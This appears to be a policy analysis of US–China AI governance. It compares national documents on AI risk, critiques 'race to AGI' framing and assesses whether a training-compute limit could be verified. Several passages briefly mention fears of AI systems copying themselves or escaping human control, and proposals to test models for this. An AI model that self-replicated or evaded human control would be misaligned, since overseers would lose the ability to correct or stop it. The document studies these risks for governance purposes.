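| CnAISDA, February 2025 | Universities and state research bodies | Catastrophic and existential risk | No apparent staff or budget of its own |
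| WAICO, proposed July 2025 | Chinese government | Neither, among its stated priorities | Founding agreement, secretariat and training places |

The measures that cost Beijing most have the least to do with catastrophic risk, and those that address it directly cost very little.

### Comparing American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues tested how far the two countries' stated concerns overlapped. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, ranging from regulations to companies' technical papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They sorted 430 passages by subject and graded the overlap on each as strong, moderate or weak. Two of the researchers graded each subject separately and settled disagreements by discussion, so the grades depend on their judgement.

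| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; difficulty of interpreting AI systems; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
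| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are on fairly easy subjects, since almost any regulator wants reliable products. Dangerous capabilities matter more for catastrophic risk, but the two countries often meant different things by the term. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find online. A model could pass the Chinese kind of test by refusing forbidden questions and still help an attacker who asked a series of harmless-looking ones.

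Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control, but American documents discussed these dangers much more.

The comparison soon became outdated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese documents predate the safety framework and the companies' commitments. Over the following year, China wrote more about catastrophic risk while the US government moved away from the subject.

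### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China's concern about AI safety is sincere. They write that China is not racing towards AGI, is taking "meaningful steps on governance and safety" and is keen to cooperate on risks. Their evidence includes the plenum text, CnAISDA and work on a national AI law that began in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, and Loke co-wrote the document comparison.

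By the test used here, most of their examples required little sacrifice from China. Still, Chinese leaders repeated the message at home, where they had less to gain from it diplomatically. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. It warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. A Chinese standards body later published guidelines on AI emergencies, but they mention the risks of the most advanced systems only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

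Singer and colleagues give more weight to diplomatic motives. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, although they believe the experts who built it are genuinely worried about catastrophe. SESEC similarly describes WAICO as the product of a long effort to build an alternative to existing international rules.

A divide between worried experts and status-conscious leaders fits the evidence best. It explains why people close to the government could write frankly about extinction while the government gave them little support. It also fits the Geneva talks, where diplomats reportedly treated that danger as almost theoretical.

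Beijing's motive may not matter much for easier kinds of cooperation. A government that wants a say in international decisions about AI will attend regular talks and sign statements, and it can benefit from an incident channel without expecting AI to threaten humanity. But a verified limit would require Beijing to restrict its own developers for the sake of safety. Its restrictions on content show that it can restrict them, but nothing it did by 2025 shows that it would do so to prevent loss of control over AI.

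The United States would not have done much better on the same test in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. Washington had promised $11 million to an international network of AI safety institutes, about a third of it through USAID, the foreign aid agency his administration largely dismantled. The administration did keep the American safety institute, under a new name and with many of its functions.

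### What Washington knew

Much of the Chinese record was available in English. The Party published its own translation of the plenum text, and TC260 did the same for the framework. CSET, whose alumni had helped to write the chip rules, translated the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which sets out how Chinese companies should assess their models. American officials could have followed what China was doing, though it is hard to know how many did.

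The Americans who went to Geneva in May 2024 had much less evidence of Beijing's views on extreme risks. China's only binding rules on generative AI were about content, and its statements on human control were short and general. The Americans' impression that Beijing cared little about extreme risks was reasonable at the time. Most of the better evidence emerged as Biden's term was ending and Trump's was beginning. The mismatch was clearest in Paris in February 2025, when Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the same summit where Chinese experts launched an association to discuss it.

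In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that American policymakers keep hearing that China barely discusses AI risk and has no real plans to regulate, and that AI companies often use such claims to lobby against regulation. If they are right, race framing hid a possible partner from American policymakers as well as making compromise politically harder. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't name any official who was misled, and scarce public information also contributed to the ignorance. Four months after CnAISDA's launch, Singer and colleagues noted that little had been publicly reported about it.

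American officials knew about at least some of the Chinese rules. In its AI Action Plan, the White House complained that Chinese models were censored to satisfy regulators. It saw the content rules as part of the Chinese threat, which was a fair but incomplete view.

The international network of safety institutes, which the United States first chaired, included no Chinese institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count this as a setback for cooperation. But the network was already forming in August 2024, when China had no national institute that could join. American critics of cooperation also had a practical objection, that sharing methods for testing dangerous capabilities could help China develop those capabilities.

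### Developments in 2026

Chinese leaders gave AI governance more attention in 2026. Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time that July, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Chinese researchers also published more on the safety of advanced AI. Their monthly output of papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in Jewish World Review.

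Official priorities changed more slowly. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, TC260's priorities for 2026 included companion chatbots, data protection, and the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

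The most promising development may be a new use for the old content rules. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that regulators have built a flexible system of compulsory registration and testing, and have begun to apply it to companion chatbots and AI agents. They could add tests for whether a model can copy itself or evade human control. Chinese developers would then have to spend time and money on safety, which would make this a much more credible signal than any Beijing had sent by 2025.

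## The race to AGI in American strategy, 2024–2025

As Chinese institutions began writing about loss of control over AI, prominent Americans made their most explicit case for beating China to AGI. A former OpenAI researcher argued for it in June 2024, the chief executive of Anthropic that October, a congressional commission in November, and the White House in July 2025. They disagreed about what winning meant and what, if anything, to offer China.

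### From a decisive lead to policy

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about China, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improved themselves. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not save the losing side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat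 such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He therefore wanted AI companies to lock down their secrets, build their computing clusters in the United States and work with the military and intelligence agencies. He also argued that a longer lead would help safety. With a two-month lead, he wrote, America would have no margin for caution, but with a two-year lead it could pause for six months, if necessary, to make sure it could control its systems.

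Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also believe that falling months behind could mean permanent defeat, so each side would expect the other to cheat. American and Soviet negotiators had an easier task in the 1980s, because both countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons and neither could gain much by secretly building more. He did imagine a deal with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". China would then accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

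This objection to a treaty assumes that a lead of months could be decisive. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt this because knowledge of AI spreads quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model. Arbel and Tokson also expect diminishing returns from using AI to improve AI, since hardware and electricity would still limit progress. If they are right, a country would have less reason to break a treaty, because it would gain only a brief advantage.

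Dario Amodei's proposal sounded gentler but would have required more of Beijing. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for an "entente" in which democracies would expand their AI capacity quickly and deny their rivals advanced chips. According to Transformer, he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and the economic benefits of AI as a carrot. To share in those benefits, countries would have to support the coalition's "strategy to promote democracy" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", meaning a world in which democracies keep the upper hand (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

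Aschenbrenner had offered China non-interference, but Amodei's terms would have required the Chinese Communist Party to support a system of government in which it could lose power. It is hard to see why Chinese leaders would agree to that unless they had already lost the race. Even so, the strategy was gaining support in the national security, AI safety and technology communities, according to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk.

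In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation included no offer to China, even after an American victory. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

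The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and likened the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson quote the plan's prediction that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Officials therefore called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's sceptical advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The plan proposed no bargain with China, but it did not assume that a single breakthrough would decide the race. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this looser idea of winning angered security experts in Washington, who objected when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

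Only Aschenbrenner and Amodei described a settlement with other powers, and both placed it after an American victory. Their reasoning supports critics of the race framing, because anyone who accepts it should refuse to bargain until the race is over. But the administration that used race language most freely had largely dropped the premise that made an early agreement seem unwise.

### What China was aiming for

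Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", conceding that it had not yet done so but recommending that America plan as though it would. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attacked this kind of assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025). In his view, it is a fiction that China and the United States are already racing for a decisive advantage, though Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that AI could one day let the leading country consolidate its lead indefinitely.

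Transformer argues more fully that American companies, investors and advisers built this story and projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. The article draws on a paper that its writer and the outlet's editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently confirm his view. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre that employs the writer. A foundation concerned with catastrophic risk might welcome an account that blames corporate lobbying. But the article also says, less flatteringly for the foundation, that two of its grantees, CSET and RAND, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking.

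China's published plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. On AGI, the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase may be less ambitious than it looks in English, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted attempt to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step that a large state-led AGI project would probably require.

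Chinese companies talk more like their American competitors. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Transformer counters that their spending is much smaller. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach. Andrew Yao, a convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, thinks true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

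China may have held back partly out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Daniel Remler had drawn a similar conclusion after Geneva. If so, a defender of the chip controls could argue that China was not racing because the controls were working. The plans show what Beijing intended to do with the chips it had, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do with more.

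There is little public evidence that the Chinese state was in the race to AGI that Aschenbrenner and the commission described. The contest described in the Action Plan was more real, because the two governments were competing for influence. China wanted its own AI used throughout its economy and was courting developing countries.

### How the framing might do harm

A false belief that the United States and China are racing could start a race between them. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country treats the other's defensive preparations as a threat and responds with more of its own. American officials who believe in the race spend more and regulate less, Chinese officials take this as a sign of hostile intent, and their response then seems to confirm the Americans' belief. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to *Situational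 Awareness*. It argues that Aschenbrenner did more than describe a dangerous world, because treating AI as a matter of national survival makes military responses seem natural and shared danger seem secondary.

By the autumn of 2026, American talk of a race had not clearly drawn China into one. More than two years after Aschenbrenner's essay and more than a year after the Action Plan, Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was determined to race to superintelligence. The cautious phrase in the five-year plan could be an early sign of a shift, but a government might well add such a phrase after watching AI improve for several years. Aschenbrenner himself predicted that Beijing would recognise the importance of AGI when it saw AI automating software engineering and companies reaching enormous valuations. He may be right, so a Chinese AGI programme would not by itself show that American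 rhetoric had caused it.

There is little direct evidence of harm to cooperation. The best-known example is the Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai about the Action Plan. Transformer got the remark second-hand from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was there for the World AI Conference. The participant was also talking about guardrails inside China, which bear only indirectly on an agreement with Washington. The damage can't have been total, since Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation that same month and prominent Chinese scientists signed another statement on red lines.

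American officials have provided better evidence of how they thought, but only some of it supports the critics. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and that the administration had calculated its moves to keep China from getting ahead on AI. The same officials had gone to Geneva and negotiated the statement on nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within about a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

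Race framing did not stop these officials from talking to China, but it may have narrowed what they were willing to discuss. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who expects speed to decide the military AI race, told the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official with that view could still discuss accidents with China, but would find it much harder to accept a limit that slowed American development, even if inspectors could reliably verify compliance.

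### Companies and safety researchers

Companies had been warning about China long before these essays, and used the warning for almost any purpose. The table gives some examples from Transformer.

| Who invoked the race with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models |
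| OpenAI, in its 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data |
| The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Nvidia | Fewer export controls |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls |

Nvidia and Anthropic both said that America should win but drew opposite conclusions about selling chips to China, so the race framing evidently did not settle which policy the government should choose. It helped people win support for policies they already favoured. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything will "get it done". The AI Now Institute adds that describing AI as an arms race can win American companies support from foreign governments as well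 as their own.

Some people who feared AI used the same language. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei both built on the idea. They differed from the lobbyists in what they wanted to impose on American developers. Aschenbrenner wanted much stricter security and was willing to give up part of America's lead for safety, while the groups lobbying against SB 1047 and state laws wanted fewer obligations for American companies, regardless of the effect on that lead.

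Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to separate than their demands. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls hold back. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Both men stood to gain if Washington believed them, though this doesn't show that they were insincere.

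Fear of AI did not always lead researchers to favour racing. Tegmark describes a growing split among people who work on AI safety, in which one camp considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own side to build it first, safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, belongs to the other camp. He and his colleagues predicted a race between the United States and China in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, but did not endorse one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). By July 2026, Kokotajlo was arguing for a verified deal with China to slow down (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026).

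The corporate version of the race framing probably did more to hinder cooperation, although it was aimed at domestic law. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians have used the race to persuade governments that every safety rule helps a rival. Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on returning to office, had included basic safety reporting requirements. David Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without asking whether China would do the same. He cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof, but DeepSeek released it on the day of the revocation, so he was justifying the decision after the fact. An incident channel with China would depend on companies' reports, so officials who drop reporting requirements as a handicap in the race are removing something they would need for such a channel.

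### The case for a clear lead

The strongest defence of racing is that China would not have cooperated anyway, so America's only safe option was to stay well ahead. Bill Drexel made this case in 2025 in *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for CNAS, whose analysts had doubted the arms-race framing a few years before. *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, summarises Drexel as saying that only a clear American lead would make the future safe. Both Drexel and the commentator regard past attempts at direct cooperation with China on catastrophic risks as an illusion, though the commentator would not rule out cooperation in future. China's suspension of nuclear talks and its failure to answer a crisis call give this view some support. It is harder to reconcile with the Lima statement, which the two presidents had agreed only months before Drexel's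 report.

Others wanted a lead over China as bargaining leverage, without wanting to win a race to AGI. *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), a RealClearWire opinion piece from the same month as the Action Plan, argues that nobody should build superintelligence, including the United States. The United States could propose this to China as a deal, backed by the ability to stop China from building superintelligence if it refused. In Aschenbrenner's plan, by contrast, the United States builds superintelligence first.

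Both versions face the problem that a rival on the verge of losing may not wait for an offer. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, makes this point. Their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, warns that a country close to superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage rather than give up power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that makes up one part of their strategy, alongside nonproliferation and competition. The warning came partly from supporters of competition. Schmidt had led the commission that said America "must win", and Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Aschenbrenner also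 saw the danger, and hoped that a generous offer would prevent a desperate attack.

The American lead also had to be large, and it may not have been. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Benchmark scores are a crude measure and don't account for how many users each country can serve with its chips. But Sebastian Mallaby also estimates a lead of only three to six months, far closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no room for safety than to the two years he hoped for. Someone who followed Aschenbrenner's advice to wait for a decisive lead before negotiating would still have been waiting when the two governments agreed to a dialogue that September.

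Talks therefore did not require a clear lead. Aschenbrenner's best precedent for a binding limit is nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries with the bomb offered others help with peaceful nuclear power in return for not building one. That bargain worked mostly with countries that were years from a weapon and had little prospect of matching the American arsenal. A China that is months behind and has thousands of its own AI researchers is in a position more like the Soviet Union's.

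## Whether an agreement could have been verified

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty with China would fail because each country would expect the other to cheat. Someone who rejects his view of superintelligence could still accept that objection, since governments rarely give up something valuable on trust. If neither country could check how the other was using its computers, they could not have agreed on a serious limit on AI, however Americans described the competition.

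### Why countries refuse inspectors

A country could in principle let inspectors in to prove that it was keeping an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this usually fails because inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

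Coe and Vaynman treat both conditions as limits on the probability that monitoring will detect a violation. Suppose a country would cheat unless inspectors had at least an 80% chance of catching it, but inspections with more than a 60% chance would expose its defences. No level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so there is no deal, even if both countries would be better off with one. If inspections exposed its defences only above 90%, a detection probability between 80% and 90% would work.

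The minimum amount of inspection an agreement needs rises with the reward for cheating, so a belief that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive makes an agreement harder to police. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, temptation alone never rules out a deal, because the two countries can make inspections as thorough as necessary if those inspections reveal nothing else of military value. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore incomplete unless he shows that close inspection would be impossible or too revealing, though for AI it may be both.

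Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though that doesn't show that fear of inspection caused all of them.

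An AI agreement would be difficult to verify because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military applications. Inspectors of such technologies may struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work, and may see many unrelated secrets while they try. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Nuclear inspectors therefore have to go inside, though a civilian nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other forces. An AI data centre poses both problems. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a military system, and the building may also hold a company's most valuable software and data from thousands of customers.

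Both countries would have secrets to protect. American companies would worry most about exposing their algorithms and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. China would probably be as reluctant to disclose its computing power as its warheads.

### A limit of 10^26 operations

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would use more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, to train one AI system. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that a developer gets 40% of that speed. The number of chips needed for a 90-day training run is then:

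- useful operations per chip per second: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14
- seconds in 90 days: 90 × 86,400 = 7.776 × 10^6
- operations per chip in 90 days: 4 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21
- chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

At the rate given in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), these chips would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as a large industrial site. But the run would need only about one in every 630 of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips.

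The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips, and using chips newer and faster than the H100 would reduce the number further. The result also depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a threshold for prohibited training. Those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the assumptions used here, a 90-day run would need about 320 chips to reach the lowest threshold and 320,000 to reach the highest.

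Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering any computing limit meant to prevent a particular danger. They could try to slow algorithmic progress by also restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions, but research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre.

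An inspector checking the 10^26 limit would have to establish where the chips are, what they computed, and whether any other sites exist.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

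This would be harder to do with China than with most countries. Chinese chipmakers would have to let inspectors into their factories, and American export controls give China a strong reason to build more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the methods are technically feasible, not how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming their owners. Its researchers have located the buildings that house about 15% of the world total, but they looked only for the largest sites. Under an agreement, governments would first declare what they had, and inspectors would then look for undeclared chips.

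### What the chips computed

Knowing where a data centre is would not show whether its owner was obeying the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that leading developers were already approaching clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. At the speeds assumed above, a cluster of 300,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in under ten days, and it could spend the rest of the year legally answering users' questions.

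Most later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that software built into each chip occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The chip would also record a short code that matches only that copy and doesn't reveal its contents. The developer would keep a full record of the training data and settings. When inspectors found a code on a chip, the developer would have to produce a record that explained it, and the two sides would check the record by securely repeating parts of the training. An authentic record would show how much computing the run had used.

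Inspectors could check a small sample of chips, because a large training run would leave evidence on thousands of them. Suppose a developer used 32,000 of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China and continued a run past the agreed limit. Shavit suggests that each chip save a copy of the model weights in its memory about once every ten days. Thirty days past the limit, about 95% of the chips in the run, or 2.7% of all the chips, would hold evidence of a violation. Inspectors who checked 84 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one with evidence. Shavit estimated that checking for runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

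The number of inspectors is therefore not the main problem. These calculations assume that the list of chips is complete and that a government can't secretly disable the recording software on chips it holds. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so inspectors would have to exempt some chips for now. He presented the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems and did not claim that governments could use it yet.

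Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six methods that could support one another.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Some features are common, but technical problems remain and the user must trust the chipmaker |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could work with existing chips, but engineers still have to develop the devices and analysis |
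| Physical sensors | Measure power use to check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Could work with existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready, but dependent on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Precedents exist, but skilled liars may escape detection |
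| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other country's help | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Researchers have concluded that verification methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around technical methods until further research substantially improved them. I doubt the methods relying on people would have reassured Washington much by themselves. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would be taking an enormous risk, so American officials would know that a lack of reports proved very little.

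Research since then has made early progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), from April, says that having AI chips certify their own work still needs research before governments could rely on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200. Those measurements don't show whether the method would work in a hostile government's data centre with 32,000 chips.

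Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites that inspectors already know about. They think continuous monitoring would be enough today, because inspectors could have the power cut if doubts remained. This is technically true, but a government is unlikely to sign an agreement that could shut down its main data centres whenever an instrument gave an unclear reading.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines on-site inspectors with limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would allow companies to run finished models but not train large new ones. It notes that the IAEA already uses round-the-clock surveillance. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government that controls its own data centres might be able to make training a model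 hard to distinguish from running one.

Inspectors have had better tools for nuclear weapons than they would have for AI. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, they could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the host country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is slightly too pessimistic for a limit on training, because inspectors would be measuring computation, which uses electricity and produces heat. But electricity use and heat are better evidence of how heavily a chip is being used than of what it is computing.

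### Whether other sites exist

Hidden data centres are the weakest point in every proposal that relies on controlling chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 or more H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling.

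A site with 32,000 chips would therefore be easy enough to find if nobody tried to hide it. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes a site of this size. They estimate that about a million chips might remain untraced even after a thorough search, enough for roughly 30 such runs at once. A developer might also divide the work among several smaller sites. All of these figures come from public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better, and the satellite figure rests on a single analysis.

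On this evidence, the United States and China could not have verified a limit of 10^26 operations with much confidence in 2023 or 2024, and probably still could not in November 2026. A limit of 10^27 would have been easier to check, because hiding 320,000 chips would be very difficult. But it would have allowed runs ten times larger, and inspectors would still have needed to know what the declared data centres were doing.

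### Agreements that need little checking

The difficulty of verification is a good explanation for why the United States and China have no verified limit on AI, but it doesn't explain well why they haven't cooperated in easier ways. Regular talks need no inspectors, and neither does a joint statement in which each country promises something it already wants to do, such as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

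With an incident channel, neither government could be sure that the other was reporting everything, but a warning can be useful even if other incidents go unreported. Joining doesn't require either side to limit its own AI. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel, while the methods for verifying a training limit were still experimental.

The timing also counts against the difficulty of verification as a general explanation. Checking a rival's computers was about as hard in May 2024, when the two governments met in Geneva, as in early 2025, when they had stopped meeting, and it was only slightly easier when they agreed to resume. Because the difficulty barely changed, it can't explain why the talks started, stopped and started again.

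Rivals also sometimes accept limits without much inspection. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead a country to turn an informal understanding into a lightly monitored agreement. In other cases, it can persuade countries that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive inspections. The United States and China might therefore have accepted a modest limit before they could reliably check it, though probably not one that either thought could decide the balance of power.

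The American and Chinese governments could also have studied verification together. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the more suitable areas of AI safety for cooperation between rivals. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements, and their work helped later negotiations. Governments can start this kind of research before they have a reliable way to inspect data centres, so the difficulty of verification can't explain why American and Chinese officials didn't attempt it for AI.

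### Whether race framing held back the research

Critics of race framing can reply that verification methods were immature partly because a government trying to win had little reason to fund them. Research was certainly scarce. Baker and colleagues count only "a handful" of papers on verifying rules for the most advanced AI between 2023 and 2025, and they list funding among the field's needs. As late as May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed about 400 research questions as needing better answers, including how governments could monitor even the computing power they knew about.

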